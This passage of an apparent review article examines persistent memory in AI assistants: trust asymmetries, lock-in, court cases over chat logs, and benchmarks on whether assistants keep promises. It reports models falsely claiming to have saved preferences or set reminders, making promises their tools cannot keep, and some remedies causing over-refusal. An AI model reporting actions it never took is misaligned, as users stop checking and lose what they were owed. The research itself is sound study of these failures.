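Kirk and colleagues judge a relationship by three psychological needs. They consider dependence inappropriate when it leaves the user less capable, makes her choices less her own, or crowds out other people. These criteria overlap substantially with the other group's list. Both groups face the same problem, because the natural way to find out whether a relationship is good for someone is to ask her, and the relationship has helped to form her answer. Kirk and colleagues propose tools to help users recognise patterns they would not endorse on reflection. That seems right as far as it goes, but someone still has to decide which patterns the tools should flag.

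### Three asymmetries between user and assistant

Years of shared history often make friends' trust in each other more accurate, but an assistant's history with a user differs in three ways that might prevent this.

The central idea of *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) is that the provider holds the shared history and the user mostly does not. Users can read their chats, and often a summary of what the assistant has stored, but the provider decides what to extract from the chats and when to show it to the model. Gaertner describes the resulting log as less what the user said than "what a system decided you meant". Ireri adds that one person rarely knows us across a whole life, which limits how much influence any one person has. A doctor knows about a user's bad back and an accountant knows about her debts, but a general-purpose assistant may have both on file, along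 with the argument she had with her brother about money.

The assistant can also cite her past words more easily than she can cite its. In the insurance case, it might say in June, "You told me in January that you hate changing insurers." A good reply would be that it told her in March she was overpaying, but she has to remember that conversation or search for it. Both remarks are in the chat history, but the product is more likely to show the model hers, because it belongs in a user profile. Her remark may no longer describe her, but she would still find it awkward to dispute her own words.

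Finally, trust that the assistant earned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Suppose it is right 98 times in 100 on scheduling and 70 times in 100 on tax, and that the user checks one answer in ten on either subject. (The figures are invented.) Over a hundred answers of each kind:

| | Scheduling | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 | 30 |
| Errors she catches, on average | 0.2 | 3 |
| Errors she misses, on average | 1.8 | 27 |

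She checks both subjects equally but misses errors fifteen times as often on tax. Her own experience won't correct this quickly, because most people ask about their calendar far more often than about their taxes. If she has asked 200 scheduling questions and 20 tax questions, the assistant has been right about 210 times out of 220, or 95 per cent. That overall figure is a terrible guide to its tax advice, which is right only 70 per cent of the time. At one check in ten, she has checked only two tax answers, and the chance that both were right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so there is only about an even chance that she has ever seen it get tax wrong.

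She also usually notices a scheduling mistake, such as when she turns up at the dentist on the wrong day, but she may learn of a tax mistake from a letter two years later, or never. Suppose an undetected error costs £20 on scheduling and £200 on tax. A check that catches every error then saves her an average of 40p per scheduling answer and £60 per tax answer. If each check takes £5 worth of her time, she should check every tax answer and no scheduling answers.

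People carried trust over from one kind of task to another before assistants had memory, and a model's fluency encourages this even in a first conversation. Memory plausibly makes it worse by making the assistant that schedules meetings and the one that gives tax advice seem like one familiar party. Manzini and colleagues observe that a user may treat the same assistant as a secretary, an adviser, a confidant and a coach at different times. Most people wouldn't let a secretary do their taxes just because the secretary managed their diary well, but when they give an assistant a different job, no change of office or face reminds them that the job is different.

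### Lock-in and memory import tools

The longer someone has used an assistant, the more they lose by leaving. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes how users who switch lose tailored memory and have to teach a new system their preferences, and how leaving is also psychologically hard when the history includes intimate disclosures. It proposes that these barriers help leading firms keep their customers and concentrate the market. *The Memory Wars* (2025) compares assistants with business software such as Salesforce, which companies hesitate to replace because moving the data is a nuisance, and calls AI memory the most potent form of lock-in yet created.

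A rough calculation shows how lock-in protects a provider that has let someone down. Suppose the missing insurance warning cost the woman £80, and she expects another such lapse this year if she stays but none from a competitor. Rebuilding her history elsewhere would take ten hours, which she values at £15 each. Leaving would cost her £150 in time and save her £80, so she stays despite her annoyance. The provider then has less reason to keep its promises to her.

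The industry has responded with memory import tools, which weaken this argument considerably. PhoneArena's *Google Gemini's new tool threatens to pull users away from ChatGPT* describes "memory lock-in" as the biggest invisible wall between assistants and credits Google with removing it. *Gemini now lets you import memory, chats from ChatGPT, Claude* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made switching to Claude easier only weeks before. If importing her history takes the woman one hour instead of ten, leaving costs her £15, which is low enough for her to switch.

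The transfer still takes some work. According to Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature*, Gemini does not connect to the other service, so users have to transfer the summary or their exported chats themselves. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, calls Claude's version simple for users who know where to look.

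Since the old assistant writes the summary, its misreadings of the user can carry over to the new one. PhoneArena warns that preferences transfer but chatbots use them differently, so the user loses some of the fit she built up through months of corrections. She may also remain attached to the old assistant. If she would pay £100 to keep it, leaving costs her £115 even with the import tool, so she stays.

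Tools that import a user's profile may also carry misplaced trust to the next provider. If a user switches after a year, the new assistant can seem as familiar on the first day as the old one had become, though she has no evidence yet of how reliable it is. Without the import, it would have seemed unfamiliar, and she might have checked its work for a while. Importing also doesn't reduce the data that companies hold about her. Her old provider keeps its copy until she deletes it, and the new one can, with her permission, combine the imported history with data from Gmail, Photos and Search.

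### What continuity offers, and what would settle the dispute

Defenders of memory answer that the critics consider the harms of continuity but overlook its purpose. Some kinds of help only work over time. If someone recovering from a knee injury gave up her exercises in the third week last time, an assistant that remembers this can help her by suggesting an easier third week. Kirk and colleagues, despite their worries, think that a well-built assistant in a sustained relationship could help a person "become more of who they want to be". *The Memory Wars* also acknowledges that memory can extend a user's abilities and improve her well-being when it fits her values and goals. *The Code That Binds Us* mentions early evidence that some users of AI companions see their mental health improve, and suggests that giving attention to an assistant may be healthier than giving it to social media.

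Too little trust also does harm. Manzini and colleagues note in their paper on trust that people who refuse to use a sound assistant may miss out on personalised education or good advice, and that older people and groups that earlier technologies served badly are the most likely to refuse. A defender of persistent memory can add that people also learn a tool's weaknesses through long use. After two hundred tasks, a user may know better than a newcomer what to double-check. This works well for scheduling, where errors come to light, and much less well for tax, where they are less likely to.

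The knee patient's case also shows how little room for error the assistant has. If it recalls her past failure and lets her off too easily, it indulges her. If it overrules her when she says she wants to stop, it does what the assistant in Yao's scene did. *When History Overrides Intent* recommends that the assistant consider remembered history but treat the user's present choice as authoritative. Most defenders and most critics could accept that rule.

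Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether memory raises trust more than it raises accuracy. To answer it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to the same model with or without memory, then measure how much they rely on it and how often it is right. Trials on trust and dependence have begun to approach this, and persuasion experiments address whether remembered details give an assistant extra influence. Another question is whether people with a long history with an assistant check its work less on hard tasks, since checking less would be harmless, even sensible, if it happened only on easy tasks such as managing a calendar.

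It also matters how many users go through all five steps (feeling cared for, disclosing more, getting better-fitting replies, checking less, finding it hard to leave). If each step happened to four users in five, independently of the others, only about a third would go through all of them. The steps probably aren't independent, since each is supposed to encourage the next, and that would raise the share. Some steps can also do harm without the rest. For example, a user who checks less may follow bad tax advice even if they would find it easy to leave.

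Testing for lock-in requires evidence about people whom an assistant has let down. If they are just as likely to stay when they can easily take their history with them as when they can't, the history isn't what keeps them. The best test of the defenders' own claim would be to follow people like the knee patient after they stop using the assistant and see whether they keep up the exercises.

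## The view that accountability needs records outside the assistant

Defenders and critics of persistent memory both focus on what passes between an assistant and its user, but a third group thinks this is the wrong place to look for accountability. An assistant has no money to refund and no licence or job to lose. If it fails to give the insurance warning in June, any loss falls on the user or a company, so a person or a company has to answer for it.

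Accountability also needs a record outside the assistant. When the assistant tells the woman about its March promise, it gives only its own version of events. It does so after the complaint, and its maker has a stake in the outcome. Shops deal with a similar problem by printing receipts. The customer keeps one copy and the shop keeps another, so a refund doesn't depend on what the cashier remembers.

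On this view, a user who doubts an assistant's account needs to check it against a record that the model can't alter and, ideally, that the company can't quietly alter either. Better recall would make the assistant's accounts right more often, but she would still need a way to check the ones she doubted. A receipt is useful for the same reason, even if the cashier is honest and has an excellent memory.

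### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The clearest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares. It also said, wrongly, that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel.

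Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. The crucial proof was a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, which Moffatt emailed to Air Canada on 5 February 2023. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

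Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Liability required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

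The chatbot's memory played no part in the case. Nobody asked the chatbot what it had said, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. The screenshot made it possible to trace what the chatbot had said, and the company had to explain it and pay damages.

The one gap in Moffatt's evidence was the amount of the bereavement fare. Moffatt had no written record of it and could only report a telephone call in which an Air Canada employee had put it at about $380 each way. The airline could have supplied the real figure but didn't, so Rivers drew an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that a party held back evidence because it wouldn't have helped that party's case. The same rule might not have been enough if Moffatt had lacked the screenshot, because a claimant still has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The tribunal didn't have to decide that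 question.

The Air Canada decision is a weaker guide to general-purpose assistants, because the airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. An assistant that misreads a user's insurance policy isn't speaking for the insurer, and the assistant's provider might dispute both that it owed the user a duty of care and that the user was reasonable to rely on the assistant.

### Chat logs in court

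Courts are now considering claims against providers of such assistants, and much of the evidence comes from chat logs. Bowen Wan, a former Amazon engineer with severe epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026 after following a plan from ChatGPT to stop taking her seizure medication. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days* reports that her father found the conversations in her account. The New York Times obtained the complete record of more than 270,000 messages over three years, according to *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

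The Times article, which The Indian Express ran as *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*, describes one exchange from that February. Wan told the chatbot that she had heard her father's voice on the phone but struggled to understand him or find her own words. It replied that there was no need to worry too much about her health. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. No court has yet decided whether the advice caused her death, which the medical examiner attributed to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

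Wan can't testify, and OpenAI says it removed GPT-4o, the model she used, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. A newer model could read the log, but it would have no more information than her father has about why GPT-4o gave those answers. The case for outside records is strongest here because the log is almost the only evidence available.

A log can also help the defence. In the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) complained that the family had quoted selectively from his chats, and said the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI argued in its filing that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides can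 still argue about causes when they have a complete transcript, but each can use it to check the other's quotations.

Some people who need a log were never part of the conversation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. A California judge gave the company four days to hand his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Her complaint also alleges that an automated OpenAI system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 and that an employee who reviewed the deactivation the next day judged it a mistake. An assistant's memory of its chats would probably not include either decision.

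The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT, is also suing over chats she took no part in. The estate says in its complaint that the case is the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). An assistant recalls past conversations only to its user, so better recall would have given these two plaintiffs nothing to use in court.

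### Traceable state and user-governed memory

Once an assistant can act as well as talk, a transcript may not be enough. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey research on agents whose behaviour depends on *state*, meaning information that persists from earlier interactions. State includes memories, but also permissions, login credentials, standing commitments and *provenance*, the history of where an item came from and what has changed it since. A payment the agent has made isn't state, because it has already happened in the world, but it has to remain traceable to the state that authorised it. Ding and colleagues write one item of state as

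s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

The right-hand column fills in the fields for the promise in the insurance case.

| Field | What it holds | The March promise |
|---|---|---|
| v, value | The content | Warn her before she renews |
| a, authority | What permits the item to influence an action | Her agreement in March |
| c, scope | The users, tasks and period it covers | Her home insurance, until renewal |
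| m, mutability | Whether and how it may change | A new entry may supersede it, but the old one stays |
| p, provenance | Its sources and later changes | The March conversation |
| r, recoverability | Links to the decisions it influenced | Any reply in June that relied on it |
| k, actionability | The kind of item, such as a preference or a commitment | A commitment |
| τ, timestamp | Its place in the order of events | March |

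Most memory systems explicitly represent only the value, according to the survey. The other fields let someone trace a bad action back to the records behind it, and also find which actions a bad record affected. If the assistant misread the policy in March, the links in r would show which later replies drew on the misreading and need correcting.

There is little research on this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how an agent used it, 72 with authority, and only 27 with rolling back its effects. These counts suggest that researchers have put far more work into helping agents recall information than into tracing what the recall led to. The survey covers published research and does not claim to be exhaustive, so a company could keep excellent internal logs that would not appear in it.

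Filling in all eight fields wouldn't by itself satisfy someone who wants an outside record, because a model that can edit the store could edit the provenance too. Some designs in the survey therefore use append-only logs, which let a system add entries but not remove them. One uses a Merkle log, in which software computes a short fingerprint from the entries. If anyone changes an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. The fingerprint can't reveal a promise that nobody recorded in the log.

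*The Future of Personal AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) also proposes taking control of memory away from the providers. It is the report of the Global Memory Workshop, which the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) organised in March 2026. Under the proposal, the user governs a single store of memory that different assistants consult. A control layer checks each assistant's permission and releases only what the task needs. The store separates what the user has declared from what a model has inferred about her, and an append-only log shows her which assistant read or changed what, and when.

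With such a log, the woman could see that in June the assistant had looked up only her dislike of telephone calls. But the common standard that the report proposes would cover preferences, goals, constraints, relationships and facts, which amount to a user profile. It leaves out the assistant's promises, though they would be easy to add. As it stands, the proposal would hold companies accountable for how they use information about her more than for what their assistants tell her. The report also leaves open who should be held responsible when a shared memory turns out to be wrong.

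### Keeping evidence and deleting it

A log that nobody can erase provides good evidence but harms privacy. Ding and colleagues consider this conflict unresolved in the research they surveyed, and a similar one exists in law. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a user demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and Article 17 lets her, in many circumstances, require the company to erase it. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that stored memories are usually kept in something like an ordinary database, so duties of access, correction and deletion apply to them more straightforwardly than to a model's parameters.

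The GDPR does allow some data to be kept as evidence. The right to erasure does not apply where someone needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. If a user needs her data for a claim, Article 18 also lets her ask a company to restrict it, which means the company keeps the data but largely stops using it. This is close to what the woman with the insurance policy would want, since the company could remove the conversation from the assistant's memory but keep it on file. But she would have to realise that she might have a claim before the data was deleted.

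Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. Gross (2026), in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, stresses that this included chats users had erased. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted with alarm that the order also covered temporary chats and some business customers' output that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

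In January 2026 a district judge upheld a further order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The law firm Pearl Cohen explains that the judge compared the logs with secretly recorded telephone calls and found the privacy interest in the logs weaker, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The news organisations wanted the logs for their own case, so users lost some privacy to provide evidence that wasn't meant to help them.

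Users also have reason to fear that their own logs could be used against them in court. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York let prosecutors inspect a defendant's exchanges with an AI platform, ruling that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for work prepared for litigation covered them. But in a private lawsuit, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (June 2026).

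The workshop report suggests something close to attorney-client privilege for conversations with AI. This might let people keep their histories without giving their opponents evidence to use against them, and since a client can waive privilege, a user could still produce her own chats. Depending on its exceptions, though, the privilege could also have kept the ex-boyfriend's logs from the woman who was afraid of him.

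Suppose the woman with the insurance policy deletes the March conversation because it mentions the burglary, and in July she complains that the warning never came. She has to prove the promise, but she deleted the evidence of it. An adverse inference probably won't help her. The tribunal in *Moffatt* described it as a response to a party that fails to produce evidence "without sufficient explanation", and her request to delete the conversation gives the provider a very good explanation.

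In a dispute like this one, deletion mostly hurts the user, who carries the burden of proof. The provider loses the transcript too, and in another case that transcript might have cleared the provider. Deletion can also hurt someone who had no say in it, as when a harasser deletes chats that his victim would need as evidence.

### Who can use the record

The company may still control a record kept outside the assistant. The woman can read her chat history, but she may not be able to find out which memories the product loaded in June, or whether its settings page shows everything it has stored. If the provider holds the only copy of that information, it could change the record even though the assistant can't. The provider can't change a screenshot she saved herself, but most people don't take one until something has already gone wrong.

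Few users would read a full log even if they had it. Reading Wan's at ten seconds a message would take 750 hours. Her father and the reporters had a powerful reason to search it, but a user who vaguely thinks the assistant once mentioned her renewal will probably just ask the assistant. For many users, what the assistant recalls in conversation may be the only record they ever see. This is a serious problem for the view that outside records make the assistant's own memory irrelevant. If the assistant quoted the March promise and linked to the original conversation, the user could check its account without searching the log.

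Outside accountability is also slow. Moffatt waited nearly fifteen months from the refund application to the decision. Few people would go through that to recover the £80 that the missing insurance warning cost. Wan's log was complete too, but her father examined it only after her death. The prospect of damages may push a company to build a more careful assistant, but the user needs the warning in June, and an assistant that consults a commitment ledger is more likely to give it. The sensible arrangement is probably a ledger that the assistant reads before acting but can't rewrite, with a copy for the user.

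### Six questions that divide the three views

How much each view gets right depends on the answers to six questions.

1. **Do assistants keep the commitments they make?** Defenders of memory expect an assistant to act on a promise it can see. Experiments with commitment ledgers test this, and if models often ignore the entries, users will have to rely on outside enforcement.
2. **Is what an assistant remembers accurate, complete and open to the user?** If it is, asking the assistant could often replace searching the log. If it isn't, the outside record becomes more important, and so does a user's right to see it.
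3. **Does memory make an assistant more inclined to agree?** Critics expect it to. An assistant that adopts a user's remembered beliefs would also be a poor source on which of them was wrong in March.
4. **Does shared history raise trust and dependence beyond what is warranted?** Defenders think long use can teach people where an assistant is weak, while critics think it teaches them to stop checking.
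5. **Do remembered personal details make an assistant more persuasive?** If they do, a provider has more power to exploit what its product knows. A transcript might show what the assistant said without showing why it worked.
6. **Can memory be designed to keep the record and limit the harm?** The three views could largely be reconciled if an assistant can keep a reliable record of its own conduct while storing much less about the user. Otherwise, every gain in accountability would have to be weighed against the influence that comes with it.

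## Do assistants keep the commitments they make?

An assistant that promises the woman with the insurance policy, "I'll warn you before you renew," can fail to do so in four ways. It may be unable to warn her because the product runs only when she writes to it and keeps nothing between chats. It may have a tool for saving the promise but not use it. It may save the promise but, when she asks in June how to renew, help her without mentioning it. Or it may recall the promise and break it because her renewal brings in a commission. She is stuck with the overpriced policy in each case, but a better memory would help with only some of these failures.

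Researchers began testing assistants' commitments separately in 2026. The experiments use simulated requests, chats and games, and none tracks whether a real product keeps its commitments over months of real time.

### Promises with nothing behind them

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if it is about something after the current reply that neither the assistant's tools nor the way the product runs could make happen. "I'll email you the summary" is empty if the assistant can't send email. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the assistant runs only when the user writes, and "a colleague will call you back" is empty if it can't pass work to a colleague. Because this depends on how the product is set up when the assistant makes the promise, a checker needs only the reply and a list of tools, and doesn't have to wait to see whether the promise is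 kept.

Tang and colleagues put together 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request to remember an allergy or to say when a job finishes, and sent them to five versions of an assistant. One version had no tools. Another had a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets it do anything later. The other three each had those basic tools plus one more: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to hand a ticket to human staff. The model received descriptions of its tools but no information about whether it would run again after replying. Tang and colleagues say companies configure their models this way in practice.

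A reply failed if it made an empty promise, reported an action that never happened ("Done! I've set a reminder"), or promised something possible without using the tool needed to do it. The table gives averages for four open-weight models (ones anyone can download), each with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Version of the assistant | Replies that fail | Replies that report an action that never happened | Promises that are empty |
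|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% | 2.0% | 34.8% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% | 10.4% | 65.4% |
| Basic tools and tickets | 23.7% | 2.3% | 56.0% |

When the models had no tools, failure rates ranged from 35.5 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7 per cent for Ministral 3 14B. The models could answer honestly but did so unreliably, since 41.2 per cent of replies in that version plainly declined or told the user how to get the result without the assistant.

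Every request in the test asked for something to happen later, and 153 of the 293 came from templates the researchers wrote, so 45.9 per cent is not the rate at which chatbots make empty promises in ordinary use. Requests taken from real voice-assistant commands led to failure 26.2 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues also searched logs of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with chatbots that had no tools. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated about 0.39 empty promises per thousand replies, a low rate mainly because few people then asked a chatbot to do anything later. The automatic checker also flags too much. If every flag that human annotators disputed was a false alarm, the rate with no tools would still be at least 31.5 per cent.

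OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies under the same conditions. It mostly declined, and in 5,860 replies it never claimed to have done something it hadn't. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the whole study, including its own answers, and the human annotators checked only the other four models. Its scoring would have to be heavily biased towards its own answers to produce a tenfold gap, so the improvement is probably real, though I would put little weight on the exact figure.

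Compared with basic tools alone, adding memory lowered the failure rate by four points, whereas adding a scheduler lowered it by eighteen. With memory, the assistant more often falsely reported that it had completed an action. It could keep a promise to remember something, but it still couldn't keep 59.5 per cent of its promises because they required it to act when it wouldn't be running.

The March promise can be read either way. If "I'll warn you before you renew" means "I'll bring it up when you ask me about renewing", memory is enough. If it means "you'll hear from me in late May", the assistant also needs a scheduler, and without one it can't keep the promise, however well it remembers. The woman has little reason to notice the difference in March. But if the policy renews by direct debit and she never opens a chat about it, an assistant without a scheduler won't warn her, and she loses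 the £80.

### Saying "saved" without saving

Tang and colleagues call a promise *unanchored* if the model has a tool that could carry it out but doesn't use it. Of the promises that a tool could carry out, the open-weight models left 8.6 per cent unanchored when they had memory, 7.6 per cent with a scheduler and 2.3 per cent with tickets. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail.

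In the memory version, false reports were a bigger problem than unanchored promises. Llama 3.1 8B used the save tool in 62.8 per cent of its replies and falsely claimed a completed action in 2.0 per cent. The other three models used the tool in under 20 per cent of replies and said that a preference "has been saved", with no save behind it, in 10.9 to 15.7 per cent. (Only 50 of the 293 requests asked the assistant to remember anything, so saving rarely is no fault in itself.)

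"I've saved that" is worse for the woman than "I can't do that" because it gives her a reason to stop thinking about the renewal. If the assistant had said it couldn't save it, she might have put the renewal in her calendar.

Even when an assistant actually saves a note, that may not be enough to keep its promise. The checker counts a promise as anchored if the model called a suitable tool, and doesn't compare what the model saved with what it promised. A note reading "home insurance renews in June" would pass, although it records only a fact about the user and omits the assistant's promise to warn her.

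Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest adds a few factual sentences to the model's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. A "capability card" goes further by giving the model rules, such as never to promise a later action it hasn't scheduled. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. Each remedy may cause over-refusal, where the model declines something it could have done. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

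| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helps a model that cannot act later, but it barely helps one that has a scheduler and fails to use it. In the memory version, stating the facts lowered failures from 28.8 to 22.6 per cent with no over-refusal. The card lowered failures by 25.2 points, and rewriting raised over-refusal by 5.0 points.

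Rewriting makes the reply honest but doesn't change the tool calls, so a user who asked for a reminder learns that she won't get one. This helps if she then sets her own alarm, but the assistant keeps no more promises than before. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that neither the card nor the rewriting makes a model use its scheduler every time it should. They say this gap remains in GPT-6.1 Sol too, but the evidence for that is thin. The model left 1.2 per cent of its promises unanchored, with a confidence interval from 0 to 4.0 per cent.

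### Remembering at the right moment

Once an assistant has stored a promise, it has to act on it at the right time. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*, as distinct from recalling something when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests it with conversations in which a user might mention a cello in the boot of a taxi, talk about other things, and then say that she has arrived. The assistant should remind her about the cello without being asked.

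GPT-4o answered direct questions about such facts correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). But it raised the fact unprompted in fewer than 40 per cent of cases at that length, compared with more than 90 per cent when nothing else came in between. So an assistant could correctly answer "what did you promise me about my insurance?" and still fail to mention the promise when the user asks how to renew.

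Some features of the insurance case would help the assistant keep its promise. Models do much better when the user has explicitly asked for a reminder. With GPT-4.1, an explicit request raised success from 57.4 to 100 per cent on problems like the cello one, and from 31.5 to 80.6 per cent in conversations of 40,000 tokens. The assistant's own "I'll warn you" is about as explicit as such a request. Models also do better when the later message echoes the earlier one, and "how do I renew?" shares a word with the promise.

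A user's question can also make the model less likely to give a promised reminder, because the model then has something else to do. When the researchers added a separate request to the message that should have prompted a reminder, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 73.4 to 36.7 per cent. The rate for GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, fell only from 98.2 to 91.6 per cent. Newer models may do better still.

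But in conversations where the user had already dealt with the problem, GPT-5.2 responded correctly only 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for GPT-4o, which forgot more often. Much of GPT-5.2's success may come from reminding users whether or not they need it.

Adding a memory system often lowered scores. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0 per cent overall with the whole conversation in its context window, but 51.6 per cent when the system searched for relevant passages, and 41.4 and 53.2 per cent with two more elaborate memory designs. These systems look for text that resembles the latest message, and "I've arrived" doesn't resemble anything about a cello. The one design that beat the full conversation, at 62.3 per cent, always keeps a short set of important facts in the context window, and a commitment ledger works on the same principle.

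Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested something closer to a ledger. Their agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing what to do next while keeping track of errands such as taking medicine at nine or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The scoring penalises both missed errands and actions at the wrong time:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent takes, FP the number of actions it takes that aren't due, and FN the number of due actions it misses. An agent that did 54 of 81 errands on time and took 27 actions that weren't due would score 108/162, or 67 per cent.

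Across eight models, the average was 60.0 per cent without help, 62.8 per cent when the agent kept a running to-do list, and 65.1 per cent when it could switch on periodic reminders to check its surroundings. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as GPT-5.4's result, but GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 per cent.) The to-do list reduced wrong actions from 199 to 134 over the eight runs, but it didn't help agents carry an errand from one day to another, which is the part most like the insurance promise. Success on those errands fell from 44.6 to 37.5 per cent. The week contains only seven of them, so the fall was from 25 successes out of 56 to 21, which is too small a difference to conclude that lists do harm. Under every arrangement, agents completed no more than half of these errands, and no more than half of the errands whose details had changed along the way.

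A more structured store seems to do better. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps each pending intention as a separate entry with its goal, the condition for acting, whether it recurs, and links to the messages it came from. The system removes an intention if the user withdraws it or, for a one-off intention, once the agent has acted on it. On *PM-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52 per cent with no memory, 66 per cent with ordinary retrieval and 76 per cent with this store.

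The results for the smaller Claude Haiku show more clearly why the structure matters. With retrieval, Haiku missed fewer errands, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.58 to 0.75, so its score rose only from 46 to 48 per cent. With the structured store, its false-alarm rate fell to 0.08 and its score rose to 73 per cent. Bei and colleagues were testing their own design, so an independent trial would be welcome.

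### Who can call off a promise

A promise can also end before anyone acts on it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) study this in a simulated company chat in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* Alice asks the assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering equipment when a quote arrives, and the assistant agrees. Someone later cancels the request, and then the condition is met.

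Wei and colleagues treat a commitment as something owed to a creditor, and their rule for who can release the assistant from it follows from that. If the creditor is Alice, she can release the assistant, and so can a person she has named to decide or someone the operator's policy authorises. Her manager can't do so merely by outranking her. If a colleague reports that Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should ask Alice.

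The researchers built 1,440 episodes that vary who cancels, how they put it, how long the assistant has to wait, and whether its instructions include a written release policy. They used some episodes to tune the test and report results for 1,080. Without a policy, six models made these errors:

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Carries out a released promise | Drops a binding promise after someone without authority speaks |
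|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The last column should be read against how often each model drops a promise that nobody cancelled, which is the baseline for forgetting. Llama drops promises just as often when nobody has said anything, so it is mostly forgetting rather than obeying the wrong person. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17 per cent comes entirely from one badly written task, not from forgetting. In that task, Alice asks for an announcement without supplying the text, and the model asks her for it.

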